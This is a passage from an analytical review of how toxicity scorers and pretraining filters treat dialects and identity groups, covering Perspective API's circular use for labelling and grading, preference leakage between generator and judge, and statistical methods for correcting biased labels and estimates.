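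The filters could still be unfair even though the dialect model makes errors. If a filter removes much of the real AAE but little of the text mislabeled as AAE, the measured gap would be too small. To settle this, researchers could have AAE speakers confirm the dialect of a few thousand web documents and then measure how many of the confirmed documents each filter removes.

### Filters and the people a text mentions

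Filters can also remove text according to whom it mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, identified about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five Common Crawl samples, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata. They then applied seven filters. These are the removal rates for three of them:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
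|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, compared with popular web pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock word list, which C4's makers used, removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, but it removed so few that women's share of mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The second quality filter removed more mentions of men and raised women's share to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of the word list but not of these quality filters. In a pipeline that used both, the quality filter would change the final corpus much more than the word list.

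*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the June 2026 audit of four filters and three guardrail models, reports far higher rates. The audit's sentences came from the same Common Crawl snapshot and mentioned people's gender or region of origin.

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
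| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrail models flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. But the other three filters showed little difference or flagged transgender mentions less often.

According to the audit's description of its method, the rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If so, the filters' rates for each group should add up to at least 100%. They add up to 100.9% for transgender mentions but only 77.3% for cisgender mentions, so the description can't be right for both groups. Even so, the sentences can't be an ordinary sample of the web. The Shutterstock list flagged nearly half of the cisgender mentions in the audit, but at most 4.2%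 of the mentions in any group in Stranisci and Hardmeier's study. The audit included identity words as well as named people, but this is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold difference.

Counting only flagged sentences can create a false gap between groups. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a word list flags 200 from each. Other filters flag another 200 sentences about the first group but only 50 about the second. Among the flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 50% for the first group (200 of 400) and 80% for the second (200 of 250), but its true rate is 2% for both. The guardrail models' rates could be distorted too, since their results tended to match the Shutterstock list's. If that list accounts for more of the sampled sentences about transgender people, the guardrail models will probably also flag more of them.

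The audit didn't match the sentences for content either. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central America, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. These rates are so high that most of the sentences probably came from one kind of page, perhaps pornography, and the systems weren't reacting to the region's name. Mentions of transgender people may also be more common on pornographic pages, which the Shutterstock list is meant to remove. Comparing sentences that differ only in the word "transgender" would show whether that word changes the verdict.

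Two linguistics students decided whether to keep each of 500 of the audit's sentences in a training corpus. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrail models flagged. These figures aren't general error rates, because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed. Reweighting the sentences to correct for this would give a better estimate. The overall percentages also don't show whether the filters' mistakes were more common for transgender people than for cisgender people.

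The result also depends on how one combines the two students' answers. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance). If both students removed the same number of sentences, these figures imply that each removed about 17%. Deleting only the sentences that both removed would cut about 9% of the sample, while deleting those that either removed would cut about 24%. Five hundred sentences are enough to show that these two students often disagreed with the systems, but two people can't represent the range of views on pornography, drugs and politics, which were among the subjects of the disputed sentences.

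### The case for filtering

The web contains a lot of spam, repetition and pornography, and a good filter helps developers with limited computing power choose the more useful text to train on. Filtering can also remove harmful depictions of a group. Deas and colleagues' annotators found fewer inappropriate or stereotypical AAE texts in the filtered version of C4, although they hardly agreed on which texts were stereotypical.

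Even a crude filter may do little damage to a model's general abilities. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers used a deliberately overbroad keyword list to remove most discussion of AI from a training corpus. They replaced the flagged documents, 9.3% of the total, with others from the same corpus, and all the resulting models had similar scores on standard benchmarks. But such benchmarks contain little African American English (AAE), so similar scores after removing AAE wouldn't show that the model still understood the dialect.

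The strongest recent evidence for less filtering comes from Mohri and colleagues. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and trained models on all of it or on one of five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample. But models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough.

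Mohri and colleagues tested how well the models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts. Two of these corpora had themselves been filtered, so training on unfiltered text gave better results even on the kind of writing that filters select. The advantage could be even larger on writing that filters remove, but the researchers didn't test dialects or measure how much text from each group remained after filtering.

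Computing requirements are a serious obstacle to training on unfiltered text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on the output of one standard filter at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. This threshold is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens. Most developers still have a good reason to filter for now, though the finding makes it harder to assume that the text they remove is worthless.

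### Choices for a builder

The simplest change is to loosen the cut-off. In the example at the start of this section, moving it from 0 to 1 means the filter removes 16% of A's texts instead of 50%, and B's share of the corpus rises from 3.9% to 4.5%. But it also leaves more low-quality text and a larger corpus to train on. Sampling by score, as GPT-3's developers did, is a compromise that keeps some low-scoring texts but not all.

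A quota by source can help if the groups publish in different places. Suppose a corpus has 60,000 news pages, 1% of them by group B, and 40,000 forum pages, 10% of them by B. Within each source, the filter scores both groups alike, but it scores forum pages worse than news pages. A builder wants to keep 50,000 pages.

| Method | News pages | Forum pages | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60,000 | 40,000 | 4.6% |
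| One cut-off for all pages | 42,000 | 8,000 | 2.4% |
| Best half of each source | 30,000 | 20,000 | 4.6% |

The quota restores B's share without anyone having to guess who wrote each page, but it doesn't remove bias within a source. If the filter kept only 35% of B's forum pages while keeping half of all forum pages, B's share would be 3.4%. A quota by dialect would address this directly, but the dialect model that Deas and colleagues tested could fill much of that quota with lists of rappers' names.

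Using no filter avoids the filter's bias but leaves the web's own imbalances. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51% of C4's pages were hosted in the United States, and that India had only 3.4% as many pages as the US despite its large English-speaking population. C4's blocklist can't explain most of an imbalance this large. Adding sources from an underrepresented group may therefore reduce the imbalance more than changing the cut-off would, if the writers agree.

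Whichever option they choose, builders should save a random sample of the rejected texts with their scores and the name of the filter that removed each one. Without it, nobody can later measure the filters' false-positive rates or tell which filter caused a loss. Outsiders usually can't collect this sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers of recent models rarely publish their filtering code or the text it removed.

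## What happens when one scorer supplies the labels and grades the results

A biased score does limited harm if someone later checks it against better labels. Many projects skip this check and use the same scorer to label or filter the training data and to grade the finished model, so the grade can't reveal the scorer's errors.

### How a copied error earns a perfect grade

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 posts in African American English (AAE) and 1,000 other posts, with 100 toxic posts in each half. A toxicity scorer catches 90 of the toxic posts in each half. It wrongly flags 135 of the 900 harmless AAE posts, but only 45 of the 900 other harmless posts.

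Model 1 learned from this scorer's labels and now gives every post the same label as the scorer. Model 2 learned from corrected labels. It differs from the scorer only on 90 harmless AAE posts, which it rightly leaves unflagged. These are the results for the AAE posts, with the scorer's labels as the standard:

| | Scorer's label: toxic | Scorer's label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 flags | 225 | 0 |
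| Model 1 doesn't flag | 0 | 775 |
| Model 2 flags | 135 | 0 |
| Model 2 doesn't flag | 90 | 775 |

Over all 2,000 posts, Model 1 gets a grade of 100% and Model 2 gets 95.5%, but their true accuracies are 90% and 94.5%. In a fairness audit with the same labels, Model 2 would appear to miss 40% of the toxic AAE posts and none of the other toxic posts, although it treats the two dialects alike. A developer who tuned Model 2 to improve its grade would reintroduce the bias.

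A model that writes text instead of classifying it can lower its average score, where s = y + b(A) + e, by reducing y, the real toxicity, or by writing less about groups with a high bias term b(A). Suppose 10% of a model's texts mention gay people and the scorer adds 0.3 to each of them. If the model stops mentioning gay people, its average score falls by 0.03 even though its writing is no less toxic.

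### Perspective in both roles

Perspective API is the best-documented case. Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers that used it as a training filter, 61 that used it to evaluate language models, 83 that tested it as a detector, 50 that used it to measure online discussion and 18 that criticised it. They put each paper in one category and have no category for labelling, so the counts don't show how many projects used Perspective both to label or filter training data and to evaluate the results. They describe this circular use through examples, and acknowledge that this part of their argument rests on qualitative evidence.

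Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective both to label the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* and to score a language model's continuations of them. They scored sentences from a web corpus and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, then cut each sentence in half and scored both halves. The first half became a prompt, which they called toxic if it scored above 0.5. The model continued each prompt 25 times. One of the two main results is the toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher.

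This statistic magnifies small differences in the scorer's false-positive rate. If Perspective wrongly flags a share f of harmless continuations and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − f)²⁵

This is 22% when f = 1% and 40% when f = 2%. A one-point difference in f between two dialects would therefore look like a difference of about 17 points, even if every continuation were harmless.

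Gehman and colleagues knew about Perspective's biases and checked its scores by hand. They agreed with it on 88 of 100 web documents but only 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure is more relevant to grading models, although with samples this small the difference could be due to chance.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses Perspective both to label its training text and to grade the results. The method generates text with GPT-2, scores it with Perspective and sorts it into five groups by score. It trains the model to associate each group with a marker, then generates text using the marker for the least toxic group. On harmless prompts, Perspective gave Quark a toxicity probability of 3.5%, compared with 36.0% for an older method that trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic text.

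Human raters found no such difference. In paired comparisons, they judged Quark's output less toxic in 12% of cases and the older method's less toxic in another 12%. But the two measures aren't directly comparable. If the 25 outputs for each prompt were independent, the toxicity probabilities would correspond to about 0.14% and 1.8% of single outputs, a difference that raters could easily miss. The tie suggests that a tenfold difference in the score meant little to readers, but it doesn't prove Perspective's ranking wrong. Raters did judge Quark less toxic than the older method on creative writing prompts, by 16% to 10%, and less toxic than unmodified GPT-2 on the original prompts, by 21% to 7%.

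Researchers still use this set-up. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing language models, takes prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and grades the responses with Perspective. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same in a replication study, and lists Perspective's tendency to flag AAE among its limitations.

### What human raters found after filtering

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, provides the best numerical evidence of the loop. The researchers removed documents from the C4 corpus that Perspective scored above a threshold, trained 1.4-billion-parameter language models on the rest, and graded the models with Perspective. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents and reduced the toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 44% to 17%. Adding two other methods reduced it to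 1%.

Human raters also found the treated models less toxic on average. But after the strongest treatments, most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

As a model produces fewer toxic outputs, false positives make up a larger share of what a scorer with fixed error rates flags. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are toxic, and the scorer catches 90% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It flags 108 outputs, of which 17% are false positives. If training reduces the number of toxic outputs to 10, the same scorer flags about 29, of which 69% are false positives. From then on, a developer who keeps lowering the score will mostly remove harmless text, including harmless text about gay people.

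Welbl and colleagues also gave the filtered model tweets in AAE and in white-aligned English as prompts. Perspective measured a toxicity probability of 22% for AAE and 14% for white-aligned English. Human raters gave the outputs average toxicity scores of 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for white-aligned English, which suggests that the gap came from Perspective. However, the raters scored only 100 outputs per dialect, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.12 to +0.08, so their scores don't rule out a real gap of the size that Perspective measured.

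### Damage to the models

A model that learns to avoid a group's language may also become worse at processing it. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a medium-sized GPT-2. One of the methods tested, PPLM, trains a toxicity classifier on the model's internal states and adjusts those states as the model writes to make the output less toxic. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

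These two sets of tweets weren't matched, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap. The comparison between dialects is stronger because each AAE tweet had an equivalent in white-aligned English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high for AAE as for white-aligned English. With a second method, GeDi, the ratio grew as the researchers strengthened the treatment, and approached 400. GeDi is an extreme case, since its default strength made perplexity almost infinite and the main comparison used a much weaker setting. But crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models continued AAE prompts less well than white-aligned ones, and most often complained that the text drifted off topic.

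The methods learned from comments that people, not Perspective, had labelled, so the experiment shows how bias in labels reaches a model, but not how grading with the scorer that supplied the labels hides that bias. Xu and colleagues did use Perspective to filter the test tweets, discarding those it scored as toxic. This would also have removed harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flags. Detoxification may do the most damage on these tweets, so the test could understate the problem.

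Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger models when they used Perspective to filter the training data. The standard model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about women than on text about men. They also lost more accuracy on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones.

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 2021 experiment on a recent model, and the closest newer evidence is mixed. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang. The toxicity classifier used to filter the Dolma corpus flagged 7.8% of them, and a classifier trained on ToxiGen flagged 31.2%. They then tested a one-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma. If the toxicity filter had caused the model's difficulties, the model should have been worst at predicting the terms with the highest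 toxicity scores, but the correlation wasn't significant.

The model was worse at predicting slang that received low scores from Dolma's quality filter, although the study's explanation reverses the direction at one point. The filter may have removed too much slang, or unusual text may both receive low scores and be hard to predict. Training a second model without the filter would distinguish between these explanations.

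*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), by contrast, concludes that safety training may reduce a model's tendency to simplify its answers for AAE speakers. It compared the standard Llama 3.1 8B with a version whose safety training had been removed. Without safety training, the model's answers to AAE questions scored 11% higher on a scale of reading ease, while accuracy fell by only 1%. Simplifying answers is different from predicting AAE poorly, so this result doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that GPT-2's problems carry over to models with modern safety training.

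### Silent updates

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and compared the results with the scores published in 2020. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, which the paper reports as a drop of 49%, although the counts give 46%. The number of full sentences in the highest quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228.

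Many of the changes corrected mistakes. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Prompts that lost their toxic label often contained words such as "black" and "white", so the update may have reduced bias against some groups. But a model trained on the 2020 labels would still have learned the old errors, and would now score worse because of them. Updating the scorer can therefore reveal a circularity that was hidden while the same version both supplied the labels and graded the results.

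More often, updates to the scorer make comparisons unfair. HELM, a public benchmark, had graded 37 language models with Perspective at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, the share marked as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Such a large move for so small a change also shows how close the models were. HELM used 1,000 prompts with five outputs each. Even if all 5,000 outputs were independent, each model's share would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, which means many neighbouring models were already too close to rank reliably before the update.

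Copying scores from older papers can also make comparisons unfair, because Perspective changes over time. Quark queried Perspective between January and May 2022 but took most of the results for competing methods from a 2021 paper. If Perspective became more lenient in between, Quark had an unfair advantage. Rescoring the same outputs from another method, UDDIA, lowered their average maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6% only months after a conference had accepted the UDDIA paper.

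### The closure and the proposed replacements

Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, and after that nobody will be able to use it to rescore old outputs or grade new ones. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. Perspective doesn't report a version number, so they recorded the time of each query. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Some of those datasets may have lost posts since the scores were collected.

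The archive lets a developer run a new scorer on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The developer can't recover scores from earlier versions of Perspective unless someone published them. The archive also doesn't help with grading a new model, because Perspective has never scored that model's outputs.

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor. The five technical ones are fixed versions, a clear statement of what the tool measures, the ability to take context into account, scores that reflect disagreement between people, and separate tests for each language. The other five concern governance, including independence from any one company, open training data and stable funding. Under the heading of independence, they also say that no tool should both label training data and grade the models trained on it. They compare the existing alternatives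 with some of these requirements:

| Alternative | Improvement on Perspective | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Users can download it and keep one version | It learned from Jigsaw's competition data and covers 7 languages instead of 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | None that the review identifies | OpenAI can change the model without changing its name, and the 13 categories are fixed |
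| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Users can supply their own definition in the prompt | Results depend on the prompt, and users rarely keep track of its versions |

They judged, from the tools' design and documentation rather than from tests, that no available classifier has both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures. For open models, a builder can solve much of the versioning problem by saving the model's weights and the exact prompt. Establishing what a model measures is harder, because its scores may not match the written definition, as the errors on hate against women showed.

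Grading with a different tool doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Detoxify follows Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, as Perspective does, so it may count the same mistakes as correct in a model trained on Perspective's labels.

### Checks that reveal a loop

The first check is to grade the model with a second scorer trained on different labels. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) trains a language model to avoid text that one toxicity classifier flags, then reports scores from that classifier and a separate one. If only the training classifier's score improves, the model has probably learned to score well on that classifier rather than to be less toxic. The second scorer also has to suit the texts. Here it was da-electra-hatespeech-detection, whose name suggests a model for Danish, but the prompts were in English.

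Welbl and colleagues took a similar precaution when they filtered their models' outputs with their own classifier and kept Perspective for grading. But they trained this classifier on comments released by Jigsaw, so the two tools could still share some errors. Before relying on a second scorer, a builder should find out who labelled its training data.

Language models can form the same loop when one writes the training examples and then judges the model trained on them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) defines the problem as an inflated score that arises because the generator and the judge are related, for example because they are the same model. Comparing the judge with an unrelated one isn't quite enough, since one judge may simply be more generous. A better test uses two judges, J and K, and one student model trained on data from each:

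excess = [J(student of J) − J(student of K)] − [K(student of J) − K(student of K)]

Suppose J gives its own student 7.5 and K's student 6.5, while K gives them 6.8 and 7.0. J scores its own student 1.0 point above K's, and K scores J's student 0.2 points below its own, so the excess is 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2 points. A judge's overall leniency cancels out because it raises both students' scores equally. Human ratings would be needed to determine how much of the 1.2 points comes from each judge.

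Human labels are most useful where the candidates disagree. If two classifiers give a post the same yes-or-no label, they are both right or both wrong, so the post can't affect which of them is more accurate. For N posts:

accuracy of Model 2 − accuracy of Model 1 = (posts only Model 2 gets right − posts only Model 1 gets right) / N

In the example at the start of this section, the models disagree on 90 of 2,000 posts and Model 2 is right about all of them. Its accuracy is therefore 4.5 percentage points higher, which people can find by labelling 90 posts instead of 2,000. If there are too many disagreements to label, a random sample will do. The annotators need to know the dialect and shouldn't see the scorer's labels. This method can't find errors that both models share, so the builder should also label a random sample of the posts where the models agree.

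Finally, builders should record enough detail for someone else to repeat the scoring:

- Save the raw scores, the texts, and the scorer's version or the date of each query. Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model joins a benchmark. If its scores have changed, all the older models need new scores as well.
- Record which score the pipeline used. RealToxicityPrompts uses Perspective's score for the whole text, but HELM used the score for the first section that Perspective marked, so their results aren't comparable. Length limits matter too, since Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text.
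- Record the threshold and the reason for it. Gehman and colleagues read a score as the probability that a text is toxic, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic. In a corpus with a toxic share p, the odds that a text with score s is toxic would then be s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p), provided the texts are otherwise similar. If 5% of the corpus is toxic, a text that scores 0.5 has only a 5% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has a 32% chance.

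## How to correct biased labels and the estimates built on them

A builder who finds that a scorer is biased may want to repair its labels or correct a figure calculated from them. Filtering requires the right decision on each text, because adjusting a total doesn't bring deleted text back. To report how much of a corpus is toxic, the builder needs only an accurate total, which can be obtained even if thousands of individual labels are wrong.

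The examples below continue the earlier case, in which 10% of the texts in each group are toxic. The scorer flags 90% of the toxic texts in both groups, but it also flags 5% of group A's harmless texts and 15% of group B's.

### Masking group terms

Before scoring, a program can replace every group term with the same placeholder, so that "my Muslim neighbour" and "my Christian neighbour" both become "my XYZ neighbour" and get the same score. This requires only a list of terms and a scorer that still works on text containing the placeholder.

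Masking group names removes meaning. "Children shouldn't be allowed to vote" describes the law in most countries, while "Women shouldn't be allowed to vote" is misogynistic, but masking makes the two sentences identical. Masking a slur removes the insult. Another option is to score each text with several group names in turn and average the results. This keeps the sentences natural, but it multiplies the amount of scoring and still treats the two sentences about voting alike.

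Masking fails when other words, such as "mosque" or a first name, reveal the group. A minimal-pair test can't detect the remaining bias. It changes only the words that the program masks, so both versions always get the same score. To detect this bias, the builder needs natural text with human labels. For dialect, the equivalent of masking is to translate each text into standard English before scoring, but the translation may lose an insult or add one.

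### Recalibrating by group

Recalibration replaces each score with the share of texts at that score that people consider toxic, calculated separately for each group. In the example, 67% of A's flagged texts are toxic, compared with 40% of B's. Flagged texts get a new label of 0.67 in group A and 0.40 in group B, and unflagged texts get about 0.01 in either group. The average label is now 10% for both groups, which matches the true rate.

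These labels should stay as probabilities. A threshold of 0.5 would label all of A's flagged texts toxic and none of B's, so the dataset would miss every toxic text from B.

Recalibration requires knowing which group each text belongs to, and having human labels from each group across the whole range of scores. With 400 labels spread evenly over ten score bands, each band has 40, and its 95% margin of error can be as wide as 15 percentage points. Subtracting a constant from each group's scores, as OmniTOX does for languages, takes far fewer labels but corrects only a constant error. Neither method can fix a scorer that ranks harmless texts above toxic ones.

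### Group-specific thresholds

A builder can also leave the scores alone and give each group its own threshold. This works perfectly if the scorer adds the same amount to every text from a group. It works less well in the example because the scorer separates toxic from harmless texts less accurately in group B. Suppose the scores of B's toxic and harmless texts follow normal distributions with the same spread. Raising B's threshold until its false-positive rate falls from 15% to 5% would reduce the share of toxic texts caught from 90% to 75%. If B is the group the texts mention, more attacks on B would get through.

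Critics of separate thresholds object that two texts with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. Supporters reply that a single threshold already treats comparable texts differently when the scorer's error affects their scores. That reply is convincing only if an audit shows that the scores are wrong. Even then, the law may forbid separate thresholds in fields such as hiring.

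Another objection is that the builder has to know each text's group. A dialect classifier would assign some texts to the wrong threshold, and someone could add a few dialect spellings to an abusive post to get a more lenient one. Setting thresholds by language or source avoids much of this problem, because builders usually know both. Critics also argue that separate thresholds disguise a weak scorer. The drop from 90% to 75% supports this, but a threshold is quick to change and easy to reverse while someone builds a better scorer.

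### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Ideally, a score would mean the same thing in every group, and error rates would be equal across groups. A scorer generally can't achieve both if toxicity is more common in one group's texts than in another's.

Let p be the share of a group's texts that are toxic, T the average score of its toxic texts and H the average score of its harmless ones. The group's overall average is pT + (1 − p)H. If the scorer is calibrated, so that 30% of texts with a score of 0.3 are toxic and so on, the overall average must equal p. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

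p / (1 − p) = H / (1 − T)

If T and H are the same in two groups, the right-hand side is the same, so p must be too. The only exception is a perfect scorer, with T = 1 and H = 0. An invented scorer that gives every text either 0 or 0.5 shows the effect on error rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxic texts | 100 | 200 |
| Texts that score 0.5 | 200 | 400 |
| Toxic texts among these | 100 | 200 |
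| False-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 11% | 25% |

In each group, half of the texts with a score of 0.5 are toxic, so the scorer is perfectly calibrated, but harmless texts are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group B as in the other group. The proof concerns average scores, so the error rates could happen to be equal at a particular threshold.

Equal error rates usually matter more for a filter, because the false-positive rate is the share of a group's harmless text that the filter removes. Calibration is more useful in a dataset that stores probabilities for other people to use. Equal error rates and calibration don't conflict in the main example, where toxicity is equally common in both groups. In other cases, they can seem to conflict when they don't, because estimates of p, the rate of toxicity in each group, come from human labels, and biased annotators can make one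 group's texts look more toxic than they are.

### Training with group-dependent label noise

If the builder knows how often the labels are wrong in each group, training can allow for it. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, use two error rates for each group. In the case of toxicity, ε⁺ is the share of toxic texts labelled harmless and ε⁻ is the share of harmless texts labelled toxic. They then change the loss, the penalty that a model receives for a wrong prediction. For a text labelled toxic, the corrected loss is:

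[(1 − ε⁻) × loss if toxic − ε⁺ × loss if harmless] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

For a text labelled harmless, the two error rates and the two losses swap places. In group B, with ε⁺ = 0.10 and ε⁻ = 0.15, the corrected loss for a text labelled toxic is 1.13 times the toxic loss minus 0.13 times the harmless loss. Averaged over the labelling errors, the corrected loss equals the loss from true labels.

Wang and colleagues tested this correction on five datasets of personal records, such as census data for predicting income. They flipped labels at random, at a different rate for each group. On the census data, a model trained on the flipped labels had a gap of 8.4 percentage points between men and women in its true-positive or false-positive rate, whichever gap was larger. The corrected loss reduced the gap to 1.5 points and raised accuracy from 76% to 81%. But on a credit dataset with only 1,000 records,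 it increased the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points.

A real scorer's errors may be harder to correct than random flips. The method assumes that every harmless text in a group is equally likely to have a wrong label, but a toxicity classifier's errors tend to occur in texts that contain particular words. Wang and colleagues also estimate the error rates without human labels, by looking for labels to which a model trained on the same data assigns a low probability. If errors always go with a dialect, the model will learn them and won't assign them a low probability. It is safer to estimate the rates from an audit sample, a random sample that people label.

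They also show how biased labels can hide unequal error rates. If a model has the same error rates in two groups when measured against the noisy labels, they derive:

true gap in false-positive rate = |measured true-positive rate − measured false-positive rate| × |difference in ε⁻|

Measured against the scorer's labels, a model that copies the scorer in the main example looks perfect, with a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0, and the formula correctly gives a true gap of 10 points. But the formula isn't valid for every model, because its proof assumes that the predictions contain no information about the truth beyond what the noisy label contains. A perfect classifier violates this assumption, so the related formula for group B gives it a true-positive rate of 36% instead of 100%.

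### A few human labels and many automatic ones

Developers often have a small set of human labels and a much larger set of automatic ones. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, compared ways to combine 46,232 human labels with 878,620 from neural networks. The most accurate method was to train on all the labels and then continue training on the human labels alone. Its AUC was about 94.9%, compared with about 94.2% for training on only the human labels.

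The 46,000 human labels, which are expensive to collect, improved accuracy but barely changed the group gap. Under every method, a harmless comment that mentioned an identity group scored higher than another harmless comment between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. The model trained only on human labels was the least biased, but only slightly, which suggests that most of the gap didn't come from the automatic labels. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels may also have been biased.

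### Correcting a reported figure

Correcting a total is easier than repairing labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method (PPI) that needs only an audit sample of n texts with human labels, plus the scorer's labels for these and for N other texts:

corrected rate = scorer's average over the N texts + average of (human label − scorer's label) in the audit sample

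The second term estimates the error in the scorer's average, with the opposite sign, so the errors cancel on average, however bad the scorer is. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

Suppose the scorer has labelled 10,000 texts from each group, and people have labelled another 400 from each. These are the expected results:

| | Group A | Group B |
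|---|---|---|
| Scorer's average | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| Average human label minus scorer's label | −3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 10% |

The correction removes the false gap between the groups, but it adds uncertainty. The 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(variance of scorer's labels / N + variance of the differences / n)

The first term is small because N is large, so the margin depends mainly on how much the differences vary. Each audited text has a difference of −1 if the scorer wrongly flagged it, +1 if the scorer missed it and 0 if the labels agree. In A, the labels disagree on 5.5% of texts and the variance is 0.054. In B, they disagree on 14.5% and the variance is 0.129. The human labels have a variance of 0.09 in each group, which is higher than the variance of the differences in A but lower than in B.

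For B, the untuned correction is therefore noisier than counting toxic texts in the audit sample. Human labels alone give a margin of error of 2.9 points. The correction reduces it to 2.4 for A, which the scorer scores more accurately, but increases it to 3.6 for B.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the scorer a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human average in the audit sample + λ × (scorer's average over the N texts − scorer's average in the audit sample)

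The two scorer averages estimate the same quantity, so their difference is zero on average and any fixed weight gives an unbiased result. If the audit sample happens to contain too many texts that the scorer flags, it probably also contains too many toxic texts, and the second term adjusts for this. A weight of 0 ignores the scorer, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best weight is:

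λ = covariance of human and scorer's labels / [(1 + n/N) × variance of scorer's labels]

This is about 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B. The scorer now improves both estimates, though it helps A more:

| Method | Margin for A | Margin for B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| PPI, untuned | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| PPI with the best weight | 2.0 | 2.5 |

With the best weight, 400 human labels and the scorer are worth about 860 human labels for A and 555 for B.

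The Rogan–Gladen correction is an older method from medical testing. It estimates the share of toxic texts that the scorer catches (the sensitivity) and the share of harmless texts that it leaves alone (the specificity), then solves for the true rate:

corrected rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples. The margins in the table come from the paper's formulas.

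### Design-based supervised learning

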